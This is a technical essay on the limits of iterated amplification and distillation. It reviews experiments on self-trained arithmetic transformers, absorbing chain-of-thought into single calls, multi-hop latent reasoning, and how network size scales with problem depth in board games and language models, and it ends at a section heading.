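Lee and colleagues trained a transformer with 14 million parameters on its own answers, and it learned to add 100-digit numbers. They also tried the method on other tasks, using six layers throughout. Nobody split the problems into parts, so this was iterated amplification without its usual amplification step. Progress depended on the network going slightly beyond its training in each round, sometimes with help from a filter or a vote.

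| Task | Correct answers supplied up to | Level reached | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, digits in reverse order | 16 digits | 100 digits | none |
| Copying a string of digits | 10 digits | over 120 digits | none |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | 75 digits | length of answer |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | 10 × 10 digits | length and vote |
| Shortest path in a maze of 30 points | 9 steps | about 30 steps | agreement of three networks |

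The result for reversed addition is weaker evidence of what a single call can do than it looks. The network writes its answer one digit at a time and reads what it has already written. If it starts with the last digit, each new digit depends only on two digits of the question and a carry. The work per digit is the same for 100-digit sums as for ten-digit sums, so longer sums don't require more layers.

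Ordinary addition is harder because the network has to take the last digits into account before it can write the first one. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000. After 60 rounds, the network was still more than 98% accurate on numbers of up to 70 digits.

Choosing the first step in a maze also takes some looking ahead, since a passage can lead in the right direction and then come to a dead end. The mazes had no loops, so a path in a 30-point maze can't be longer than 29 steps. This run therefore reached the hardest questions the mazes allowed, and the point where it ended doesn't show the network's ceiling.

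### What ended the failed runs

Without filters, performance on ordinary addition collapsed within ten rounds. On mazes with increasingly long paths, the quality of the training answers also fell until the network stopped improving. After seven rounds, the network correctly multiplied only 13.7% of pairs of six-digit numbers.

Wrong answers were often too short, because the network had left out digits or whole steps, so Lee and colleagues filtered out answers much shorter than the longest in the same batch. For multiplication, they added the vote among five separately trained networks. With both filters, networks of the same size multiplied six-digit numbers almost perfectly after the same number of rounds.

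This comparison is much like the one with correct answers in 2018. A network of the same size could do the task when it had better training data, so its size can't be why it failed without the filter. The maze experiments also included a check against the truth, in which a program tested whether each step followed a real passage and whether the path ended in the right place. Requiring three networks to agree worked about as well as this check.

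Lee and colleagues then tested how many errors the process could tolerate. They corrupted training answers for reversed addition in round 5 or round 20, trained for five more rounds and measured accuracy. Small amounts of error did little harm, but beyond a certain point the network failed on the next, longer sums. It tolerated more errors in round 20 than in round 5. Answers with missing digits or digits that were off by one, which resemble the network's own mistakes, did more damage than random numbers.

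The network also memorised its wrong answers. Its accuracy on the affected questions fell further in later rounds, yet it often went on to solve longer sums correctly. It seems to have learned the underlying rule and kept isolated mistakes as exceptions. The error recursion passes every wrong answer on to the next level, so it can overestimate the error on tasks that follow a general rule.

The runs that worked showed little sign of an approaching ceiling. In copying and reversed addition, the network could handle more and more digits beyond its training as the rounds went on. This margin would probably shrink if the network were running out of capacity. Lee and colleagues used the margin to take larger steps, which cut the rounds needed for ten-digit multiplication from 41 to 19. But they chose those steps by checking accuracy against correct answers, which would be impossible where nobody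 knows the answers.

An earlier experiment came closer to true amplification. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, the network simplified a sum in written steps, guessed the result after each one, and chose an answer by a vote over the guesses. It then trained to give the chosen answer without the steps. A network with 582 million parameters started from correct sums of up to six digits and reached 29 digits in about 22 rounds before accumulated errors ended the run. One with 300 million parameters started from eight digits and reached 24.

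The larger network's 582 million parameters were very likely enough for sums of 30 digits, although the fact that it got further might suggest that capacity mattered. Lee and colleagues trained a network with 14 million parameters, about forty times smaller, and it added numbers of 70 digits in the ordinary order. The two projects used different types of transformer, so the comparison isn't exact.

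In this work, a real ceiling is most likely in multiplication without written steps. Lee and colleagues report that networks trained to give the product directly did poorly on numbers longer than those they had seen, which made further rounds infeasible. Their successful networks wrote out the partial products, so they didn't strictly answer in a single call. The direct networks may have failed because a single call doesn't allow enough computation for long products, or because they hadn't found a method that works at every length. Training the same network on correct answers to longer products would help show which.

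### When nobody knows the right answer

All these tasks have exact answers, which the researchers used in different ways. In Go, the rules determine who has won even if both players make terrible moves. A reader of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* pointed out that this keeps the network's judgements tied to reality. Another commenter agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this respect than iterated amplification in general, and gave this as part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments. Those experiments used no outside score during training, but the program split every question by a sound rule and always received correct facts.

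Arithmetic also makes it easy to choose the next set of problems, because longer sums are harder. Two networks that get the same sum right write the same digits, so a program can count their votes. These advantages do not carry over easily to comparing two designs for a city's transit system. People may not know which subquestions are slightly harder than the ones the model can already answer, and two good answers may be worded very differently.

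It would also be harder to find out why progress had stopped. Developers couldn't train a copy of the network on correct answers, because nobody would have them. They could still train a larger network on the amplified system's answers and see whether it matched them more closely. This would show whether the original network was too small to imitate the amplified system, but not whether that system's answers were good.

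## How much multi-step reasoning can a language model absorb into a single call?

Language models can absorb far more reasoning than ordinary training on questions and answers suggests, but much less than they can write out. With a different training method, a small network learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing any steps, which the same network could not do at all after ordinary training. On school maths problems, that method achieved only part of the improvement that comes from writing out steps. When Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had to answer competition problems immediately, it solved about half of those that would take a strong school student three or four minutes.

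A language model can write out intermediate results, called a chain of thought, and read them back as it works toward an answer. Each token takes another pass through the layers, so written reasoning resembles amplification in using many calls to one network to produce each answer, except that the model chooses the steps itself. Training the model to give the same answer without writing out the steps is distillation.

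As with reversed addition, answering without written steps only approximately matches a single call. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out that the model still makes one pass per token, so it gets 18 passes when it writes an 18-digit product, though it can't write down intermediate steps.

### Removing the steps a few at a time

Multiplication, which Evans and colleagues chose as an example of likely failure, is in some ways an easy test. Fully splitting the product of two nine-digit numbers gives only 81 single-digit products. Threshold circuits of constant depth can multiply numbers of any length, so the TC⁰ theorem doesn't rule out multiplication in a single call.

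*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) was an early attempt to absorb the written steps. It used a teacher model that wrote out its working and trained a second model to predict the teacher's internal activations from the question alone. With GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters and 12 layers, this method multiplied four-digit numbers with 97% accuracy but five-digit numbers with only 10%.

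Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that worked much better:

1. Train the model to write its working and then the answer. For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360 and the answer is 408.
2. Delete the first few tokens of the working from the training examples and keep training. The model now has to produce the rest without them.
3. Continue until no working is left.

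They deleted eight tokens in each pass through the training data, and wrote all numbers backwards so that the model produced the last digit first. The results for GPT-2 Small were:

| Digits in each number | Tokens of working | Accuracy with written steps | Ordinary training on answers | Steps removed gradually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 148 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
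| 9 | 246 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

The method is fragile. When Deng and colleagues deleted 16 tokens per pass instead of eight, training on seven-digit numbers failed. Accuracy was also much lower when they deleted the working from the end instead of the beginning. Deleting a few more tokens than planned about 2% of the time helped, because it prepared the model for the next stage. Two runs on nine-digit numbers differed only in their random seed, yet one learned the task and the other didn't. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that a network is too small.

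With 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small still needed some written steps. When it kept only some of them, it was right more than 70% of the time and four times as fast as when it wrote them all. Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's limited capacity. But they also cite an experiment in which GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits directly, from specially prepared data that mixed shorter and longer numbers. So apparently a network of this size can represent 11-digit multiplication, and training by gradual removal didn't produce the right parameters.

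### A solution that ordinary training misses

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked for the smallest case in which gradual removal works and ordinary training fails, and arrived at four-digit numbers and a two-layer transformer. The transformer got all 1,000 test products right when trained with gradual removal. The same architecture got about 1% right after ordinary training on the same products, and a 12-layer network did no better.

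The difference comes from the middle digits of the product. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, as a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …. To get digit k of the product, add up every aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, and then add the carry from the previous digit. Call this running total tₖ. Its last digit is digit k of the product, and whatever stands in front of that digit is the next carry. For 12 × 34, the running totals are

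- t₀ = 2·4 = 8, which gives the digit 8,
- t₁ = 2·3 + 1·4 = 10, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1, and
- t₂ = 1·3 + 1 = 4, which gives the digit 4.

This is 408 when read from the last digit to the first. With four-digit factors, t₀ depends on only one product of two digits, but t₃ depends on four such products directly and six more through the carry.

Under ordinary training, the network quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right, but it never learned the other four. Training changes the parameters in small steps, each meant to reduce the error. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network got stuck at a point where it did not combine the distant digits it needed and no small change would have made it start doing so.

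At various positions in the text, the successful network's first layer combined one digit from each factor and stored information about their product. The second layer then collected the stored products needed for the digit being written. Bai and colleagues could estimate the running total much more accurately from this network's activations than from the failed network's.

They then tested their explanation by training the two-layer network to predict the running total tₖ as well as each digit of the answer. With this addition, it reached 99% accuracy without being trained on written steps.

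*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the long distances between dependent digits arise only from writing numbers in a line. If the products of digits are arranged in a grid, each step needs only neighbouring entries, and a network with 321 parameters can multiply. That network applies a local rule repeatedly, so it isn't an example of a single call with a fixed number of layers, but it does confirm that multiplication needs very little storage.

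The two-layer transformer can therefore represent four-digit multiplication with accuracy at or near 100%, but ordinary training reached 1%. Describing distillation as finding the closest match in the policy class omits this gap between what a network can represent and what it learns. If iterated amplification levels off, the network may still have plenty of unused capacity.

Ordinary training sometimes does better. Deng and colleagues reached 29% on four-digit numbers with ten times as many examples and a network already trained on general text. They also cite a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95% when trained on answers alone.

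Iterated amplification may have some advantages here. Its training data, like the data that took GPT-2 Small to 14 digits, includes easier questions as well as hard ones. The 2018 design discards the answers to subquestions, which are intermediate results of the same kind as running totals. Developers could instead keep these answers in the training examples and remove them gradually, or train the network to predict them as an additional task.

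### Which slow procedures survived

In 2024, researchers tried to distil several slow ways of answering into Meta's language model Llama 2 70B Chat. The model first answered questions using a slow procedure, and was then trained to give the final answers directly, with all the intermediate text removed at once. The researchers used no correct answers for training. Instead, they filtered the model's own answers, for example by majority vote over repeated runs. This is essentially one round of iterated amplification with a scripted way of splitting the work.

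Two of the tasks were small puzzles. In one, the model had to join the last letters of several words. In the other, it had to work out which side of a coin was up after several people in turn had flipped it or left it alone. For both, the slow procedure was to reword the question and then answer the new version.

| Task | Direct answers before | Slow procedure | Direct answers after distillation |
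|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |

After training, the model's direct answers on the last-letter task were far more accurate than the slow procedure's, but much of that gain did not come from absorbing reasoning. Training the model on its own direct answers, filtered the same way, raised its accuracy to 69.5%. On the coin-flip task, adding a reminder that "flip" means "reverse" raised direct accuracy to 66.8% without any training.

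Distillation also worked for two less artificial tasks. In the first, the model had to answer factual questions without being swayed by an opinion in the prompt, and the slow procedure began by rewriting the prompt to remove the opinion. In the second, the model had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. The slow procedure listed several criteria, scored both answers on each and averaged the scores, which took five to six times the usual computation. The distilled model needed only four tokens per verdict and agreed with human judges more often than the slow procedure had.

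The method failed on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. These usually take several calculations, each using the result of the one before. The tasks where the method succeeded had fewer steps that depended on earlier ones. For example, scores on separate criteria don't depend on each other, so a network can compute them all in the same layers. However, only 57% of the training answers for the word problems were correct, so poor data may also have contributed to the failure.

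Deng and colleagues did better on the same problems by removing the steps gradually. The last column shows how much of the gap between ordinary training and written steps their method closed.

| Model | Written steps | Ordinary training | Steps removed gradually | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 17% | 35% | 67% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 28% | 31% | 7% |
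| Mistral 7B | 68% | 38% | 51% | 43% |

The working for these word problems was typically about 20 tokens long, less than a tenth of the working for nine-digit multiplication. So length is a poor guide to how easily a network can absorb written reasoning. Long multiplication follows the same procedure every time and most of its steps can be done in parallel, while each word problem needs its own series of steps. The very low figure for Phi-3 also suggests that training went badly in some cases, since a much smaller model recovered far more of its gap.

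*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* found a similar pattern in models not specially trained to drop their written steps. Across 15 results on five benchmarks, written reasoning helped more on tasks that the study rated as needing longer chains of dependent steps. The rank correlation was 0.66, so other causes may also contribute.

### Distilling the reasoning itself

Developers also call it "distillation" when they train a model on complete written solutions. The student learns to write similar reasoning before it answers, and it often becomes much better at hard problems. But it still uses one pass for each token of the solution. Deng and colleagues' method begins with this training, which produces a model that writes 246 tokens before it gives a nine-digit product. Only the end of the process, when the model writes none of those tokens, tests how much reasoning fits into a single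 call.

Turning off a model's reasoning mode isn't enough to make it answer in a single call. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) measured the length of answers from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model with an optional "thinking" mode. Before further training, the model wrote an average of 17,556 tokens with thinking on and 3,719 with it off. After supervised fine-tuning, its answers with thinking off grew to 14,028 tokens. When the model instead learned from a copy of itself that had thinking on, they grew to between 16,000 and 19,000 tokens after 200 training steps. If a model trained in these ways solves more problems with thinking off than it did before, the most obvious explanation is that it now reasons in its visible answer.

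Gradual removal is unlikely to handle reasoning of this length easily. At eight tokens per pass through the data, removing 246 tokens takes 31 passes, but removing 17,556 would take almost 2,200. Removing 16 tokens per pass was too fast for GPT-2 Small, but faster removal might work for a larger model, or one could shorten the reasoning first.

### Chains of facts

Even two steps can be too many for a single call if the model has only just learned the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers taught invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, then asked questions that required combining two facts without writing out the steps. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was a real fact they already knew.

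This could matter for iterated amplification. An amplified system can easily combine two facts that the network learned in the last round, because both appear in the text. If the next distilled model can't combine them internally, it has to store the combined answer as a third fact, which uses more of its capacity.

Models do better with facts from their original training. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, from January 2026, tests models on questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that he died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon.

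| Model | Two facts in a chain | Three facts in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model did little or no better than chance. The figures for Gemini are less certain than the others because Google doesn't let users turn off the model's reasoning. Any answer returned with reasoning counted as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden.

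Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 got these scores with filler after the question, namely the numbers from 1 to 300. Without it, Gemini got 46% instead of 60% on two-fact questions, and 18% instead of 34% on three-fact questions. Filler gives the network more positions at which the same layers can work in parallel, but it adds no layers and no information about the answer. A lack of layers therefore can't have been the only thing limiting the models.

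In another test from the same work, Claude Opus 4.5 could look facts up instead of recalling them. Its prompt contained tables of all the relevant facts, with the question and the tables repeated several times. It made no errors on chains of two or three facts, and it got chains of four right more than 75% of the time. The model therefore has enough layers for four look-ups in a row, at least when the facts are in the prompt. Recalling a fact from the parameters may take more layers than finding it in a table. The network may also store some facts in early layers, where later steps in the chain can't use them.

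### How long a maths problem can be

Measuring unaided reasoning on maths requires problems whose answers the model hasn't memorised. On several well-known sets of competition problems, Opus 4.5 got 80–90% right without writing out steps, and it did no worse on harder problems than on easy ones. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, from December 2025, treats this as strong evidence of memorisation. It instead uses 907 less familiar problems, mostly from an American middle-school contest and Hungarian high-school competitions. On these, the model's accuracy fell as the problems got harder.

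Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when it still had to answer immediately but the prompt repeated the problem five times. With up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, it solved 90.6%. Without written reasoning, it correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (105), but failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (8).

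When the prompt repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, a selective American high-school maths competition, three to four minutes. Opus 4.5 itself estimated these times, which were not measured on students. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon* reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found the same model could complete about half of tasks that take people 4 hours 49 minutes. METR uses different tasks, mainly in software, and lets models write out intermediate steps and use tools, so the ratio of about 80 between the two times only roughly indicates how much the additional steps help.

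Single-call ability has been improving quickly. On the same 907 problems, without repeats, Claude Haiku 3 (early 2024) got 10% right, Opus 4 (May 2025) got 37%, and Opus 4.5 got 45% six months later. Repeating the problem raised Opus 4.5's score by six points, a benefit the analysis equates with about 0.4 of a doubling in the length of solvable problems. With repeats, Opus 4.5 scored nine points more than Opus 4, which on the same scale is about 0.6 of a doubling in six months, or roughly one doubling every ten months. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the pace isn't very different from the doubling every seven months that *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives for METR's own tasks between 2019 and 2025.

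Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so the improvement could come from larger networks, better training of networks of similar size, or both. But researchers can calculate a limit on how far training could take a given network. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps. They calculate upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models and provide a program that does the same for any neural network. Such a limit holds however the network is trained, though the failures on four-digit multiplication show that a network can fall far short of it. They also find that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, probably have less serial depth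 than models that use all of them, so the limit doesn't simply rise with the number of parameters.

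## Can letting the network grow remove the ceiling?

Letting the network grow raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it. For any question that HCH answers with a finite tree, a large enough network can give the same answer in a single call, but no finite network can do so for every question. The practical problem is how fast the network has to grow as the tree gets deeper. A little extra size per level is enough if the same subquestions keep coming up, but the network may have to grow exponentially if every branch needs new work. Experiments with board games and language models show that larger networks learn more from a stronger teacher, but with diminishing returns.

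### A larger network in each round

The argument for a ceiling assumes that the policy class stays the same from round to round, but iterated amplification doesn't require this. Distillation produces a new network, which developers can give more parameters than the last. Let Π₁, Π₂, Π₃, … be the policy classes of increasingly large networks. The model after round t+1 is the member of Πₜ₊₁ closest to Amplifyᴴ(Xₜ). Each model still has a ceiling, but the ceiling rises with t.

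In the example of the hundred boxes, evenly spread training stalled once the network was full. If the developers add room for one more code, the network can learn the next answer, and with room for a hundred codes it reaches the end of the row. Growing the network can therefore make up for a poor choice of training questions, but it takes more resources than moving the training along the row.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* describes a project that enlarged its network partway through training. It began with a small network, which played training games faster while the program learned the basics, and switched to a larger one as progress slowed. The larger network started independently of the small one, so it first had to catch up by training on stored games. Head-to-head matches tested whether it had caught up. Developers can instead set up a larger network to reproduce the smaller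 one's predictions from the start, which avoids much of the catching up but may tie the new network to the old one's way of representing positions. In this project, the move from a small to a medium network succeeded, but a limited trial of a still larger one gave no clear further gain.

### One question or all questions

For any one yes/no question, some network trivially gives the correct answer, since either a network that always outputs yes or one that always outputs no will be right. The developers need a way to find the right network, and amplification provides one. Each round adds one level to the tree that the network stands in for, so if the network is always large enough for exact distillation, the process reaches HCH's answer to any particular question after a finite number of rounds.

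HCH can solve planning problems of every length, but a transformer with a fixed number of layers provably can't do so in one call. Adding layers lets it solve longer problems, but the new network also has a fixed number of layers, so some problems will still be too long for it to solve in one call.

A large enough network could answer every question up to any chosen length by storing a table of the answers, but a full table would be too large to build even for sentence-length questions. If the network can grow only polynomially with the length of the question, the theorem about strong HCH still applies. Anyone who argues that growth removes the ceiling therefore needs to estimate how much growth a given set of questions requires.

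### How fast the network has to grow

A fixed map has 64 towns joined by one-way roads. A person wants to know whether a route of at most 64 roads leads from town A to town B. She considers each town C as a possible halfway point and asks whether a route of at most 32 roads leads from A to C, and whether another leads from C to B. This makes 128 subquestions. Her helpers split each one the same way, into questions about routes of at most 16 roads. Six levels below the original question, the questions are about single roads.

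The full tree has about 4.4 trillion calls, but almost all of them repeat earlier questions. With 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of towns and seven limits on route length (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64), there are only 28,672 different questions. A network that stores 2 bits per parameter could hold all the answers in about 14,000 parameters. Each level multiplies the number of calls by 128 but adds only 2,048 parameters. The growth stops after six levels because the shortest route between any two of the 64 towns never uses more than 63 roads.

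Now suppose that each person asks ten subquestions, that all the subquestions in the tree are different, and that nobody can find the final answer without doing all the work. Suppose also that each person's share of the work takes as much arithmetic as a million-parameter network performs. A transformer's arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to its parameter count, so a network that does everyone's work in a single call needs about a million parameters per person, unless it reuses its layers.

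| Levels below the top question | Calls for the road map | Parameters for the road map | Calls when every branch is new | Parameters when every branch is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16,513 | 6,144 | 111 | 111 million |
| 4 | 271 million | 10,240 | 11,111 | 11 billion |
| 6 | 4.4 trillion | 14,336 | 1,111,111 | 1.1 trillion |

The two networks do different things, so their growth rates matter more than their totals. When every branch is new, a seventh level takes 11 trillion parameters and an eighth takes 111 trillion.

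*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* found that 1.3% of the positions its searches evaluated were exact repeats with 150 searches per move, and about 4.2% with 800. Different orders of moves can lead to positions that look identical, but many of these differ in whether a king may still castle or in how close the game is to a draw under the rules. The share of repeats rose with the amount of search, so it would probably be higher in a much larger tree.

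However, growth can stay modest even without exact repeats. The project's final network has 6.3 million parameters and reached a rating of 1,658 without search. It can't have stored most of the positions it faced, so it must have learned patterns that apply to many positions. With 100,000 searches per move, the same network reached 3,251, so those patterns covered only part of what search could find.

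### Hex boards of different sizes

The best measurements of network growth against problem difficulty come from Hex, whose board can be enlarged one row at a time. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. In each run, playing strength rose from random play to a plateau.

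Each step up in board size multiplied the training computation needed for perfect play by about seven. If the trend continued, a 19 × 19 board would take 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, times as much as a 9 × 9 board. Jones's program needed just under three hours on one graphics card to learn perfect play on 9 × 9, so learning it on 19 × 19 would take that card nearly 100,000 years.

This growth is exponential, but much slower than the growth of the game tree. Going from 9 × 9 to 10 × 10 multiplies the number of orders in which players could fill the board by about 10³⁷, so the networks must have found large shortcuts. The test was also easier than solving the game, since Jones judged perfect play by matches against a perfect opponent, and a program can draw such matches without knowing the best move in every possible position.

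Jones also found that, on the 9 × 9 board, ten times the training computation reduced the search needed for the same strength by a factor of about 15, down to a minimum of one node. At that rate, replacing a 64-node search with a single-node search takes about 34 times the training computation, and replacing a 512-node search takes about 200 times. These figures combine larger networks with longer training, so they don't isolate the effect of size.

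*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) comes closer to isolating the effect of network size. The study trained AlphaZero programs of different sizes on two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. With longer training, the curve relating playing strength to network size approached a limit. Further training then added little strength at any given size, as one would expect if each size has a ceiling.

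### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to distil the search of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, into networks of three sizes. For millions of positions, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. The networks learned to predict these estimates from about 15 billion examples. To choose a move, a network rates every legal move in a separate call and takes the best one, so its play reflects slightly more than a single call can do.

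*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) and *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describe networks trained on games from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. These networks pick each move in one call. All ratings below are relative to the network with 270 million parameters.

| Source | Parameters | Operations per move | Rating without search |
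|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues | 9 million | 14 billion | 2,025 |
| Ruoss and colleagues | 136 million | 215 billion | 2,259 |
| Ruoss and colleagues | 270 million | 427 billion | 2,299 |
| Monroe and Chalmers | 6 million | 0.2 billion | 2,105 |
| Monroe and Chalmers | 243 million | 13 billion | 2,347 |
| Monroe and colleagues | 191 million | 8 billion | 2,374 |

Larger networks played better within each project, but the gains were modest. In Ruoss and colleagues' series, the first four doublings of size added about 60 rating points each and the last added about 40, with a margin of error of about 20 points. Stockfish, at the speed used to produce the training data, rated 2,711. At 40 points per doubling, closing the gap would take about ten more doublings, to roughly 300 billion parameters. Ruoss and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger networks would close the gap at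 all. When they added layers without changing the number of parameters, performance stopped improving at around 16 layers.

A better design can substitute for a larger network. The 2026 network is smaller than the largest one from Ruoss and colleagues, uses about a fiftieth of the computation per move and plays better, though it also learned from a different teacher. Much of the improvement comes from how the network represents the relations between squares. Monroe and Chalmers found that a better representation raised their small network's move-prediction accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, a slightly larger gain than doubling its size would have given.

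The remaining difficulty increases with the depth of the tree. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a 15-layer Leela network on puzzles in which one side can force checkmate. Without search, it solved 99.6% of the one-move puzzles, 89.0% of the three-move puzzles and 70.7% of the five-move puzzles. Longer puzzles may also be harder because they give the network more chances to choose a wrong move.

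Even here, size wasn't the only limit. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) had the same network play against itself without search and rewarded it for good results. After about 2,000 training steps, its success on four-move checkmates had risen from 77% to 81%, while its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network failed, the winning move had been its second choice. Imitating the search had therefore left the network somewhat below its ceiling. When progress stops, developers may be able to get more out of their current network before training a larger one.

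### Size and data together

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how much a language model of a given size learns from a teacher. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. They scored each model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, so lower is better. The student's loss L_S follows a formula of the form

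L_S = L_T + g · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the student trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The factor g depends on how the teacher's ability compares with the student's and increases as the teacher gets better. The formula predicted the measured losses to within about 1%.

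If N and D both grow without limit, the bracket shrinks to zero and the student matches its teacher. If only N grows, the term B/D^β remains, and the student stays worse than the teacher however large it gets. Larger networks in iterated amplification therefore need more worked examples too, and each example takes several calls to the previous model and sometimes a person's time. The teachers in these experiments were ordinary language models, though, and an amplified system might be easier or harder to imitate.

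A larger network could also save data in one respect, because it is more likely to meet the condition under which Boix-Adserà proved that very few examples are enough. He also shows that when no close match to the teacher exists, finding even the best available approximation may take a great many examples, and in some settings no finite number is enough.

*Rec-Distill* (2026), a study of large commercial recommendation systems, found the same dependence on size outside language modelling. Distillation improved students of every size but did not make size less important, because smaller students gained less of the teacher's advantage.

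### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

In some experiments, a network of fixed size has learned less from a better teacher. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, trained a small image classifier with two convolutional layers to imitate classifiers with four, six, eight or ten. The larger teachers were more accurate, but the student's accuracy rose and then fell as the teacher grew. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that a large teacher can be too complex for the student to mimic. A large teacher also assigns more of the probability to its top answer, so its outputs carry less information about which wrong answers are nearly right.

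Busbridge and colleagues observed this "capacity gap" in language models too. In their formula, a better teacher lowers L_T but raises g, and beyond some point the rise in g outweighs the drop in L_T. They found that the best teacher for a larger student is a stronger one. They also concluded that the gap concerns what the student can learn as well as what it can represent. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that a larger training budget changes which teacher is best.

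Work from 2026 suggests that the effect is real but often avoidable. *SOD* (2026) reports that a student with 0.6 billion parameters did worse with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one under a standard method, in which the student learns from the teacher's feedback on its own answers. When the training gave less weight to steps where the teacher's guidance was unreliable, the student did better with the larger teacher. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that the gap appeared on some tasks and not on others. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) investigates whether students can make better use of strong teachers by running the same layers repeatedly. If so, a network could grow by doing more computation, without adding parameters.

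This problem should be smaller in iterated amplification than in ordinary distillation, because each teacher is only one round of amplification ahead of the last student. Mirzadeh and colleagues addressed it with a similar intermediate step, training a four-layer "teacher assistant" on the ten-layer teacher and then the two-layer student on the assistant. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, this raised the student's accuracy from 72.6% to 73.5%. The gap between teacher and student could still matter if developers made amplification much more powerful without enlarging the network, for example by allowing far more subquestions per round. The next model might then be worse than the one before.

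### Whether developers can keep up

Ord warns that iterated amplification of language models may "require rapidly growing parameter counts to distill each new model". He lists this alongside other ways the process could fail, such as plateauing early or needing too many steps, and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

Developers have nonetheless been enlarging their models. Ord cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computation used to pre-train language models grew about fivefold per year between 2020 and 2024, though by early 2025 he thought the pace had fallen. With ten times the computation, developers usually train a model with about three times the parameters on about three times the data. Fivefold growth in computation therefore allows the number of parameters to grow about 2.2-fold per year, or 25-fold in four years.

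This growth is far more than the road map needs. In the tree where every branch is new, each level needs ten times as many parameters, so developers would gain one level about every three years. If each round of amplification needed a network twice as large, they could run roughly one round every ten months, whereas AlphaGo Zero ran more than a thousand rounds in 40 days with a network of fixed size. Growth at this rate is therefore useful only if most rounds need little or no increase in network size.

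Larger networks also take more computation to run, and the amplified system calls them many times. If the network doubles in size each round and the number of examples stays the same, the last round uses about as much computation as all the earlier rounds together. Starting small therefore saves a lot of computation, but the total still depends mostly on the final size. Other training methods can use equally large networks, so growth that happens for other reasons doesn't by itself give iterated amplification an advantage.

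If the network can grow, the process need not level off at a height set by the first network's size. But each new network still has a ceiling, and because HCH's tree has no limit, some questions will lie above it. How soon people run into such questions depends mainly on how much of the work from one part of the tree a network can reuse in another.

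## Does continuing to break questions down at test time remove the ceiling?

If the system keeps splitting questions when people use it, it can answer questions above the network's ceiling, and the limit becomes how many calls people can run. A transformer allowed to write polynomially many intermediate steps can solve every problem in P, while a single call can't solve anything outside TC⁰. But in a wide tree, even a million calls add only a few levels. Language models from 2025 and 2026 often gained a lot from one level of splitting, but further levels helped some models and hurt others.

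### One network, two procedures

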